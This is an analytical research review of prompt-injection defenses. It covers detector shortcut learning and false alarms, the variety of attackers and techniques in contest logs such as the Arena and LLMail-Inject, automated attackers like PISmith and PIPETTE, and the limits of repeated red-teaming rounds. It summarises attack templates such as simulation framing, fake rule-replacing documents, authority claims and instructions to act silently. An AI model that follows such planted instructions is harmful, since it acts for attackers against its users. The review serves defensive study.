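Mosscap contains only attacks, so every error is a missed attack, and the share missed rose from about one in 200 to one in five. LLMail-Inject has no official test split to compare with, but the probe caught 71.4% of its attacks when Fomin left it out of training. That figure fell to 29.1% when the probe read the same layer four tokens (words or pieces of words) later. Results also varied between language models. On InjecAgent, a set of injections planted in tool responses, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with the smallest model.

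Artifacts are only one possible explanation for these drops. Holding out Mosscap also removes the benchmark's only large collection of password-extraction attempts, so the probe may not have learned that kind of attack. The accuracy figures also depend on a fixed cutoff of 0.5, although the best cutoff ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, and the two columns of the table use different samples of prompts. The comparison is good evidence that standard tests overstate how well a detector will do on a new source, but it can't measure how much of that comes from artifacts.

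Fomin tested whether the gap comes entirely from datasets that contain only attacks or only harmless text. The average gap was 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of both, so single-label datasets can't explain all of it.

### Looking for the shortcuts

Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Of the 17 datasets in the main test, 11 contain only attacks or only harmless text, so identifying one of them is enough to label its prompts correctly. The detectors could therefore have learned to recognize datasets instead of attacks, but these results don't show that they did.

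Fomin looked for the shortcuts themselves with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature represents one recognizable idea, such as role-play or garbled characters. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight, and Fomin measured how much of the weight remained after leaving out each dataset. The retention of feature j is

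r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j ),

where w_j is the feature's weight when the probe trains on everything and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. Taking the minimum means that one dataset is enough to give a feature a low score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for email headers has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 when the probe is trained without Mosscap, 2.1 without Jayavibhav and 0.4 without LLMail-Inject. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.2. Retention is the lowest ratio, 0.2, so most of the feature's weight came from one game, LLMail-Inject. A feature for text that cancels earlier instructions might have a full weight of 1.5 and weights of 1.35, 1.2 and 1.5 in the same three tests. Its retention would be 0.8, which suggests that it is useful across datasets.

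Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts. The share rises from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. A simpler check for features that appear much more often in attacks than in harmless text would have missed six of the 14. But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is an artifact. A feature for password requests would probably lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though asking for a secret password is a real sign of an attack.

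Removing all 14 shortcuts barely changed the average AUC on the datasets with both labels, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin thinks other features made up for the missing ones and therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the gap.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Google's Gemma 3, with these effects on overall accuracy when whole datasets were held out:

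| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train the detector to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 patterns of activation that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma 3) | +0.7 |

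None of the remedies came close to closing the gap, though Fomin tuned them only moderately. The second raised accuracy on LLMail-Inject by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, while removing 16 random patterns had almost no effect. This suggests that the information identifying a dataset overlaps with the information identifying an attack. The overlap makes sense because an instruction inside a tool's response is typical of InjecAgent and is also what makes the text an injection. A method that removes everything typical of a dataset can therefore remove signs of a real attack.

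A better remedy may be to draw attacks and harmless text from the same source. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested a detector for trigger-based injections on five collections of text, including Enron emails and Wikipedia. For each collection, the team prepared 1,500 documents with an injection and 1,500 without, so recognizing the collection gave no clue to the label. The detector trained only on the Enron emails, and its AUC on the other four collections was at least 0.9996. This test was narrower than Fomin's because the type of attack never changed and the team cut each text to 100 words. But it suggests that a detector trained on such data can carry over to unfamiliar documents.

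### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Learning the wrong signs can also make a detector flag innocent messages. In Fomin's test, the probe flagged 0.8% of the emails in Enron's test split when it had trained on other Enron emails, but 17.4% of Enron emails when it had trained on none. One likely reason is that most of the emails left in its training data contained attacks, so the probe learned to treat looking like an email as a sign of an attack. A company that used this detector to screen messages for an email assistant could lose about one ordinary message in six.

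Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, studied these false alarms in detectors they had trained on public collections of injections. On its own test set, their best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 (out of 1) and flagged about 1.2% of the harmless prompts. It flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they discussed subjects such as security, instructions or how AI models behave. It also flagged 48.1% of another 600 harmless prompts that the researchers had written to resemble attacks.

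These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't predict how often the detector would be wrong in ordinary use, but they matter for a company whose users write about security. The simplest detector in the study, which relies on individual words and word pairs, scored a request for help making a legal research tool resist hijacking at 0.85. It treated words such as "tool", "internal" and "disregard" as strong signs of an attack. The best detector can't be inspected word by word like this, but it also scored almost a third of the harmless stress prompts above 0.9. Raising the cutoff didn't solve the problem, because no cutoff kept F1 at 0.95 or better while flagging 10% or fewer of the prompts from public collections.

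Shire and Kim tried to reduce false alarms by adding 419 harmless lookalikes to the training data and retraining the detector. False alarms fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. A second detector improved somewhat more on the public prompts, from 46.1% to 39.0%, though with only five training runs this could be chance. The detectors seem to have learned the marks of the researchers' lookalikes, much as they had earlier learned the marks of the game. Lookalikes from public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim didn't test them.

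When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Shire and Kim calculate that if one message in 1,000 were an attack, only 7% of their best detector's alarms would be real.

Detectors that developers can download today have similar problems. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's cutoff so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts on a standard benchmark, then used the same cutoff on other harmless text. Of 339 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, ProtectAI's detector flagged 46%, the larger Prompt Guard flagged 19%, and the smaller one flagged 13%. ProtectAI's detector also flagged 40% of harmless emails and tables.

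The same detectors missed most of the injections that changed a model's behavior without containing anything harmful, such as an instruction to answer in another language. ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard each missed 69%, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed 97%. Biswas scored innocuous-sounding instructions on their own and inside ordinary documents. With ProtectAI's detector, the average score fell from 0.523 to 0.070 once the instructions were placed in documents. Meaningless padding of the same length did not lower the score, so the drop came from the ordinary text around the instruction, not the added length. Prompt Guard gave these instructions low scores in both settings and responded more to harmful wording. Neither ProtectAI's detector nor Prompt Guard recognized what makes these instructions indirect injections, which is their placement where only data should be.

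### What carries over to trained agents

A detector's high score on held-out entries from its training log is weak evidence that it will stop attacks from other sources. A developer also needs results on both attacks and harmless text from a source that contributed nothing to training. As Fomin points out, even those results don't measure how well the detector handles attackers who adapt.

The kind of detector matters too. On 25,323 LLMail-Inject emails that had triggered the tool call, two versions of a commercial text classifier caught 60% and 68%. TaskTracker, the contest's detector of task drift, caught 76% to 95%, depending on the language model it used. Abdelnabi and colleagues also instructed a language model to judge each email, and it caught 99.4%. None of these detectors flagged any of the organizers' harmless test emails, though those were synthetic and probably easier than real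 mail.

Language-model judges are not reliably better, however. The one Biswas tested flagged 2.9% of the harmless prompts that contained suspicious words, but missed 80.5% of the behavior-changing injections. Fomin found that rewording a judge's instructions could raise the share of indirect injections it caught from 11% to 93%, but the version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless text.

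Fomin's results don't show that an agent trained to ignore injections would have the same weakness. A detector can flag an attack just by recognizing which game the message came from, but an agent that recognized the game would still have to complete the user's task.

Agents could still learn shortcuts of their own. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* tested five detectors and some small language models trained by two published methods to resist injections. Of 113 harmless prompts with suspicious words added, the detectors flagged 12% to 88%, while the trained models refused 0% to 16%. The paper's text reports jumps of 40 to 50 points for both kinds of defense, but its results table shows jumps that large for only two of the detectors.

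The trained models had a different problem. Their refusals depended on where a request appeared in the prompt. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, one version of Llama 3 refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, up from 4% before the training. The model probably learned to treat whatever came last as an attack, because attacks in the training data often came at the end of the text. These models had no tools, so the exact rates may not apply to agents. But an agent trained on a log in which the injection always appears in the same place could learn a similar rule.

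Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist injections, let through fewer than 5% of attacks on older benchmarks but 32% of those replayed from LLMail-Inject. The older benchmarks relied on a few fixed templates, so the model may have learned those templates, or the players' attacks may have been harder. Separating the two explanations would require repeating Fomin's experiment with agents, by training one agent on the logs of several games and another on all but one of those games, then comparing the two.

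## How many different attackers and techniques a log contains

A log can contain many attacks but little variety, even if it combines several games. Contest organizers usually describe a log by the number of attacks in it, but 10,000 attacks could come from a handful of people who kept rewording a few techniques. A developer also needs to know how many people wrote the attacks and how many techniques they used.

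The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's log has 8,648 successful attacks from at most 464 people, who used 27 techniques by the organizers' count. The number of attacks is the least informative of these figures, because Dziemian and colleagues removed a text as a duplicate only if it exactly matched another one aimed at the same model and scenario. Two texts that differed only in the position of a comma would count as separate attacks.

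### Counting attackers

The number of contributors is misleading too if a few of them do most of the work. A better measure is the effective number of attackers, which is one divided by the sum of everyone's squared share of the successes:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

If ten people each contribute 10% of the successes, the squares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is ten. Now suppose one person contributes 60% and the other nine split the remaining 40% equally, at about 4.4% each. The effective number is then

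1 / (0.6² + 9 × 0.0444²) ≈ 1 / 0.378 ≈ 2.6.

This log has ten contributors but is about as concentrated as one with two or three equal contributors. The sum of the squared shares is also the chance that two successes picked at random came from the same person, which is 38% here. Recruiting more occasional players barely raises the effective number of contributors. It would be only about 2.8 if 90 people, instead of nine, had shared the other 40% of successes.

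In the Arena, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the chats, the submissions and the successes. Dziemian and colleagues don't give each person's share, but even if those 50 people had contributed equally, the effective number of participants would have been at most about 64. The true figure is probably well below that, since their activity is unlikely to have been even.

The formula treats players as independent, so it overstates variety when they copy each other, as they could in Tensor Trust. It can also understate variety, because one player may use many techniques.

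### Models that learn the writer

Concentration matters because a model can learn people's habits instead of the task. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this with BERT on three datasets written by crowdworkers. MNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, while OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge.

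BERT could often identify the most productive writers from their text alone, with F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.91 out of 1 for the top five in CommonsenseQA. When Geva and colleagues labeled each OpenBookQA question with its writer, accuracy also rose from 52.2% to 56.4%.

They then tested BERT on writers whose work was not in its training data. They picked five writers who had each contributed few examples and held out all of those examples as the test set. For comparison, they also tested BERT on the same number of randomly chosen examples, whose writers could appear in the training data. They did this with five groups of writers per dataset.

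| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Effective number of writers (at most) | Change in accuracy on unseen writers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 12 | −12 to −23 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 10 | −10 to +7 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 67 | −5 to +3 |

The effective numbers follow from the shares of the five most productive writers in each dataset, and assume that everyone else contributed equally.

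The 23-point drop comes from a test of only about 44 questions, so its exact size is unreliable. But accuracy fell for all five OpenBookQA groups. The CommonsenseQA results varied so much between repeated runs that they are hard to interpret.

Geva and colleagues tested whether models do worse on unseen writers only because those writers' questions are harder. They held out each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training data while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If the questions had just been harder, a small sample of them shouldn't have helped so much. The same change made little difference in MNLI, which is less concentrated among a few writers but also far larger, so either could be the reason. They recommend using different people's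 examples for training and testing.

The problem isn't inevitable, since RoBERTa lost only four points on unseen writers in the study by Nie and colleagues. People who write multiple-choice questions can also leave clues that attackers can't, such as a consistent style in their wrong answers. In an attack log, the closest equivalent is probably a player's favorite technique, which a defense could learn to block and still be vulnerable to other players' favorites.

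### Techniques and templates in the Arena

Counting techniques requires deciding when two attacks use the same one. Dziemian and colleagues had a language model tag each submission with up to eight techniques, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, a second model reduced the clusters to a short list, and the team edited the list by hand, leaving 27 techniques. They then labeled every attempt with techniques from this list, an average of four per attempt.

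The number of techniques counted in a log depends on how finely the techniques are divided. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, collected 444,498 distinct attacks from 20 public datasets and proposed a catalogue, PIAtlas, with six broad classes, such as disguising where the text came from or giving the agent a reason to comply. A later version divides these classes into 34 techniques and 132 narrower ones. The same log could therefore be counted as containing six techniques or more than 100, so counts from different catalogues aren't comparable.

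Some techniques are also much more common than others. About half of the Arena's attempts gave the agent a supposedly valid reason for the harmful action, while fewer than one in 200 relied on emotional manipulation. Applying the effective-number formula to all the technique labels reduces the 27 techniques to about 14.

Attacks that use the same technique can be worded very differently, so Dziemian and colleagues also looked for templates, meaning attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. They converted each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, linked attacks whose lists were very similar, and found five groups of linked attacks that each spanned at least three scenarios.

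| Template | Scenarios | Models | Successful attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the situation as a simulation with its own controls | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Imitates a formal document that replaces the agent's rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Uses visual formatting to present high-priority rules | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Assigns the agent an invented ethical mode | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Opens with harmless content, then adds commands | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

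The four templates that reached the most scenarios came from four different people, each of whom wrote every attack in their group. If the person who wrote the simulation template had not entered the contest, the log would be missing its most widely applicable template, but the total number of successes would have fallen by less than 1%. The log would still contain the technique, because about 9,300 attempts used some kind of simulation, game or fictional framing.

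A random split of the log would almost certainly put copies of the simulation template in both the training set and the test set. Splitting by person avoids that, but the result could depend heavily on which set gets all 63 attacks, so one such split isn't enough.

### When a larger collection gave a weaker defense

Nobody has published an experiment that varies the number of human attackers in a log and measures the effect on a trained agent. The closest evidence is a November 2026 study in which He and colleagues compared two automated attackers to see whether an attacker that succeeds more often also produces better training data.

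The attackers PISmith and RL-Hammer are language models trained through reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the target agent carries out the planted instruction. Both received the same 560 practice tasks. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%.

The team then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each attacker's successful attacks and tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. Each copy faced three attacks not used in its training. One used fixed text that imitated chat formatting, and the other two revised their text over about 250 tries per task. Each copy's score is the number of tasks that the most successful attack broke.

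He and colleagues did the same with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model in two ways. In supervised training, the agent learns to copy the actions it took on a clean version of the task. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The last column shows a third attacker, from the team's PIPETTE system.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
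|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: size of collection | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Reinforcement learning: tasks broken out of 40 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Supervised training: tasks broken out of 40 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: size of collection | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Reinforcement learning: tasks broken out of 40 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Supervised training: tasks broken out of 40 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four setups, but this is limited evidence that a larger collection can be worse. Three of the differences between PISmith and RL-Hammer are only one or two tasks, and the two Llama collections are too close in size to be a good test of whether size helps. The evidence comes mainly from one result, 19 tasks against 11, and the same two collections gave the opposite result under supervised training. If the two defenses were equally good and the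 tests were independent, a gap of at least eight tasks would still occur about one time in ten.

The agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks also completed fewer ordinary tasks after reinforcement learning, 54.64% compared with 60.82% for the agent trained on PISmith's. Some of its extra resistance could therefore come from completing fewer tasks of any kind, including the attacker's.

It is safer to conclude that PISmith's additional 2,850 attacks added little or no protection. He et al. partly blame repetition. Both attackers had incentives for variety, but these were based on wording. PISmith's incentive favored less predictable word choices and weakened once attacks were succeeding. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could earn its variety bonus by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

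To check for repetition, the team had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They condensed the descriptions into a short list of recurring techniques. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well that list explained the chat-imitating attacks from the test. An attacker that keeps finding useful new techniques should score higher as its collection of attacks grows. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stalled or fell early in training.

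### Paying for new techniques

PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for successful attacks that its list of known techniques can't explain:

extra reward = s × (1 − E)

Here s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, and E is the grade for how well the known techniques explain it. A successful attack with an E of 1 gets nothing extra, while one with an E of 0.25 gets an extra 0.75. A failed attack gets nothing, however unusual it is, so the attacker can't benefit from writing nonsense.

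The system rebuilds the list every 25 training steps. Otherwise the attacker could find one new technique and repeat it for the rest of training. The list also keeps older techniques, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to one of them.

PIPETTE's collection was the largest for both models and gave the strongest defense in all four setups. It broke only slightly more practice tasks than PISmith on Qwen3-4B (70.54%), but attacks on the agent trained with it through reinforcement learning succeeded in 8 of the 40 tests, compared with 19 for PISmith. This suggests a large collection does no harm if it is also varied. PIPETTE's score for explaining the unseen attacks was about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B, three times RL-Hammer's.

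He and colleagues don't attribute the whole improvement to variety. The three attackers also sampled tasks differently, and nobody has checked the grading model against human judgments. The 40 test tasks were known weak spots, not a sample of the full benchmark.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a similar result from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Adding machine-generated attacks that clustered on two templates raised the attack success rate on an unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. The two papers apparently share a lead author, so this isn't independent confirmation.

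Damianakis and Psounis also found that the most successful attacker need not use the widest range of techniques. They compared automated attackers on a benchmark of agent tasks, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. One attacker, Climbing the Hill, succeeded on about twice as many tasks as their own AutoPI, but its successes covered only 21 of the 34 techniques in PIAtlas, compared with 31 for AutoPI. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks included a claim to some kind of authority.

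A larger sample of attacks will usually contain more techniques, so it is fairer to compare samples of equal size. With 98 successful attacks each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and Climbing the Hill covered 16.5. This comparison still favors AutoPI, because AutoPI works through the PIAtlas catalogue one entry at a time and the comparison uses the same catalogue to count techniques. Nobody trained a defense on AutoPI's attacks, so it is unknown whether the extra techniques would help.

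### What carries over to crowds

An agent probably learns little from the thousandth rewording of an attack, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Contest players also repeat themselves, and some Arena participants seem to have used the same technique repeatedly.

The repetition has a different cause, though. PISmith and RL-Hammer each train a single model, so one successful technique can end up in everything it writes. OpenAI's team countered this by training GPT-Red against many defenders. In a crowd, one player's success doesn't directly change what the others try, and the Arena's four widest-reaching templates came from four separate people. A crowd therefore has a source of variety that a single trained attacker lacks, but it loses some of that variety if a few players write most of the log or everyone copies the leader.

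Crowds also appear to use techniques that researchers neglect. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the agent benchmarks researchers usually test defenses on cover only two to four of the six PIAtlas classes. LLMail-Inject's players, who faced live defenses, used disguised sources, obfuscated text and social pressure much more than those benchmarks do.

LLMail-Inject would be a good place to test this, because its log identifies the team behind each attempt. Researchers could train one agent on 2,000 successful attacks from a few prolific teams and another on 2,000 from many teams, then attack both with techniques that appear in neither set. If the agents were equally robust, the number of attackers would matter less than PIPETTE's results suggest.

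### Who takes part, and what the rules reward

The 2025 Arena offered $40,000 in prizes over about three weeks, and its scoring rules influenced what people wrote. An attack usually counted only if the agent concealed it from the user, and about 44% of all attempts told the agent to act silently. Another common technique, used in about 11% of attempts, was to script the agent's reply. A defense that learned to flag requests for secrecy would do well against the Arena's players but could still miss attackers who don't care about concealment.

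Rules that reward short prompts or speed would narrow a log in other ways. If shorter attacks earned more points, players would cut invented documents and long conversations down to a line or two. The log would then miss many attacks that work, since successful attacks from Climbing the Hill had a median length of 219 words, compared with 31 for those from AutoPI's sweep through its catalogue. If the first person to break a scenario earned the most, players would start with attacks that had worked before and have little reason to explore. A prize for every scenario broken has a similar effect, because it favors anyone with a template that works in all of them.

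Spending more money can't easily add variety if few people have the skills to provide it. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn in October 2026 that the pool of people able and willing to attack frontier models had shrunk. When the original Arena opened in September 2024, the targets were mostly chatbots, and its best player was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now takes more technical knowledge, because players have to understand its tools and set up the content it will read.

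Fredrikson's statement is an impression, not a count. About 15,000 people still participate in the Arena's Discord channel, though Fredrikson says the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people engaged. Community size is also a poor guide to how many people write attacks, since only 464 took part in the contest that produced the 2025 log. If the number of capable players is falling, future logs could become more concentrated even as prizes grow.

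The relaunched Arena tries to attract new participants with beginner challenges, training certificates and a chance for the best players to join real testing projects. Its $300,000 contest, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, released new scenarios every week. New participants and scenarios could make the next log more varied, but beginners who learn from the same lessons may use the same techniques.

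A contest could copy PIPETTE and pay extra for techniques that nobody has used before. The organizers would need a reliable way to recognize a new technique, because players with money at stake would probably learn to disguise old ones at least as well as RL-Hammer did.

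## Whether each further round of attacks teaches less

Organizers can recruit new players and pay for new techniques, but a contest is only worth repeating if developers learn something new from it. The two quantities that matter are the contest's yield, which is the number of new successful attacks per attempt, and the training gain, which is how much more robust an agent becomes when a developer trains it on those attacks.

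Even if attacks keep succeeding at a steady rate, training on them may not improve an agent's defenses. Players can keep breaking the agent by rewording the same attack, much as two of the automated attackers in the PIPETTE study kept succeeding with a narrow range of techniques. Conversely, successes may become rare after a developer retrains an agent, but each one may reveal a weakness that the earlier training missed.

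### Steady successes against a fixed model

Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of successful attacks on each Arena model against the number of attempts. The curves are roughly straight for all 13 models, so late attempts succeeded about as often as early ones. Those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta SecAlign and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL get steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because players found an effective strategy and reused it. The curves for two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, bend sharply at the points where players discovered templates that worked in many scenarios.

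Lines like these could appear even if players had stopped inventing new attacks. The models never changed, so a good template kept working. The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so a player could add another success to the total by changing one word or by using the template on another scenario or model. One person did this at least 63 times with the simulation template.

Damianakis and Psounis calculate that there are about 10^250 possible texts of just 50 tokens, so attackers will never run out of new wordings. They expect successful attacks to form clusters, each containing attacks built in the same way, and they expect small edits to rarely lead from one cluster to another. That would explain why the Arena's curves have long straight stretches, when players are rewording attacks within a cluster, and bends, when somebody reaches a new one. But this is a conjecture that the curves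 alone can't confirm.

Reusing earlier attacks can also keep the yield steady. Tensor Trust's designers expected players to reuse successful attacks from their own account's history, according to *What Victims Take Away*. About 55% of LLMail-Inject submissions repeated a text already in the log. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that players often tried the same email against several versions of the challenge.

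The results look different when counted by broken scenarios instead of successes. Players broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and once they had, further attempts could not raise that number. They recorded about 1,670 successes against the model, or roughly 45 per scenario.

Repeated attempts on a fixed set of targets have diminishing returns by this measure. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that at least one of 100 attempts on the model succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, that figure would be about 99%. The shortfall suggests that some targets were easy and others very hard, so the later attempts went mostly to the hard ones.

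The Arena's organizers have published only the curves for successes. They would have to plot the number of distinct techniques against attempts to find out whether players were still discovering techniques at the end.

### What a success costs

The number of successes also depends on how hard people tried, so the number of attempts per success is more informative. Players needed about 200 attempts for each success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

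Ziegler and colleagues measured this effort in minutes for Redwood Research's injury classifier. They ran three rounds of attack and retraining, each with a different method. In the first, contractors wrote examples by hand. In the second, GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

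The team then had contractors attack all four versions of the classifier with the tool. Each contractor got a random version each day and didn't know which. Successive versions took longer and longer to beat. The rise from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it, comes from a smaller experiment that compared only the first and last versions.

Counting only the failures found could have hidden this improvement. At these rates, contractors using the tool would need about 108 hours to find 500 failures in the original classifier and 217 hours to find 500 in the final one, but the count would be the same.

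Ordinary tests couldn't detect the difference either. Each of the four versions missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries in text not written to fool them.

Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so the training had removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. This supports running further rounds, because the contractors were mostly finding weaknesses that had been there from the start. But the rounds differed in method and amount of data, so the experiment can't show whether another round of the same kind would have added less.

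Time per success is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the attacker's skill and equipment. Beating the trained classifier with the tool took 26 minutes, compared with 20 minutes to beat the original without it. An attacker who acquired the tool while the defender was retraining would hardly have noticed the defender's progress. The researchers, who used different tricks from the contractors, also found more serious failures in the trained classifier.

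Attempts are a rougher measure than minutes because some LLMail-Inject players sent harmless emails to see how the defenses reacted, and the log includes those emails as submissions.

Comparing the effort attacks take in different contests is harder still. A fall in the Arena's success rate between editions could come from better models, harder scenarios or weaker players. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety. Redwood's comparison was more reliable because the same group of people attacked the old and new versions over the same period.

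### Why progress can stall after three rounds

Cost per success shows how much harder an agent has become to attack, but not whether more training data will keep making it harder. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied that question mathematically. Their basic model of repeated rounds works as follows:

1. A classifier trains on a set of examples and gets at most a small fraction of them wrong, written ε.
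2. People find the classifier's mistakes across all the cases that matter, and report them in proportion to how common they are.
3. Those mistakes join the training set, where the starting data and each round's mistakes get equal weight.
4. A new classifier trains on the mixture, and the cycle repeats.
5. At the end, all the classifiers vote on each case.

If the classifiers learned perfectly, none would repeat an earlier one's mistake. At most one classifier would get any case wrong, so a majority vote among three would always be right.

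Now suppose ε is 1% and the starting data is representative. The first classifier is wrong on up to 1% of cases. The second trains on a mixture that is half starting data and half the first one's mistakes. All of its permitted errors could fall in either half, so it could be wrong on 2% of ordinary cases or repeat 2% of the first classifier's mistakes. The third trains on three equal parts, so by the same reasoning it could repeat 3% of the mistakes of either earlier classifier. The vote fails only where at least two classifiers are wrong together. Adding up the worst cases for the three pairs gives

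(1% × 2%) + (1% × 3%) + (2% × 3%) = 0.11%,

or 11ε². Three rounds therefore reduce the guaranteed error from 1% to about a ninth of that.

Further rounds come with no such guarantee. Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which all the classifiers share a small blind spot and make other mistakes that differ from round to round. People report the blind spot every time, but it makes up only 0.5% of each batch of mistakes. The next classifier can correct the other 99.5%, still get the blind spot wrong, and stay within its 1% error allowance. Because every classifier gets the blind spot wrong, a vote among them does too, however many there are.

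In this worst case the error never falls below ε²/8. With ε at 1%, that is about 0.001%, far below the 0.11% guaranteed after three rounds, so later rounds could still help a lot in practice. The theorem shows only that errors are not guaranteed to keep shrinking toward zero. This is consistent with the 20-round study, where accuracy kept improving long after the third round before it began to level off.

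Shirali and colleagues ran simulations to see whether the stall occurs outside their proof. They trained small classifiers on images and on sentence pairs from SNLI, raising the weight of misclassified examples after each round. They kept only examples that an earlier classifier of the same design had labeled correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The average error still leveled off above zero for both images and sentence pairs. Runs whose classifiers shared more of the relevant mistakes early on tended to finish with more errors (correlations of 0.46 for images and 0.68 for sentence pairs). This supports the blind-spot explanation, but the classifiers were tiny, and the simulations reweighted existing examples instead of collecting new attacks from people.

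### Wrong labels and a more elaborate scheme

Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose 2% of all cases were labeled by coin toss. Any classifier will get about half of those wrong, or 1% of all cases. If it also makes real mistakes on another 0.5%, two-thirds of the mistakes people report will come from the random labels, and the classifier can learn nothing useful from them. These cases then fill much of the next training set. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the share of random labels is larger than ε, the randomly labeled cases can come to make up a substantial part of the training data. The classifier may then do worse on everything else.

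They also describe a scheme that can get past the ε² limit. It runs three rounds as before and treats the vote of those three classifiers as a single classifier. People look for mistakes in the vote, and the scheme starts another three rounds with those mistakes added to the starting data. After a third set of three rounds, the scheme combines the three votes in a final vote.

The guaranteed error is then proportional to ε³ instead of ε². If ε is 1%, that is one error in a million cases instead of one in ten thousand, ignoring constant factors. Shirali and colleagues prove that a second layer of voting can't square the error again, to ε⁴, in the worst case.

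The scheme needs nine rounds in sequence, which would take more than two years at one contest per quarter. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists Arena contests in April, June, July and August 2026, and at that pace nine rounds would take about a year. A developer would also have to retrain and redeploy its agent in time for each round.

### How agent games differ from the theory

Some of the theory's assumptions are too optimistic for a public game. Players report the failures they can find and get paid for, so their reports don't reflect how common each failure is. A few players find most of the reported failures, and a rare weakness might never be logged. Shirali and colleagues point out that their optimistic assumptions strengthen the negative result, since progress can stall even when people find every mistake.

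The theory also measures average error over a fixed set of cases, but an attacker doesn't choose cases at random. If an agent fails on only 0.11% of inputs, the attacker will look for those inputs and use them repeatedly. The set of cases also grows, because each new tool gives an agent new ways to fail.

A developer would also normally train one agent on all the logs together, rather than keep every past version and have them vote on each tool call. The guarantee after three rounds applies only to the vote, so a developer who deploys the latest model alone doesn't get it.

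Other differences favor the developer. The theory keeps ε the same in every round, but developers often move to a stronger model between contests. Halving ε cuts the worst-case floor by three quarters. Progress could therefore continue well beyond three rounds, although part of it would come from the stronger model, not the new attacks.

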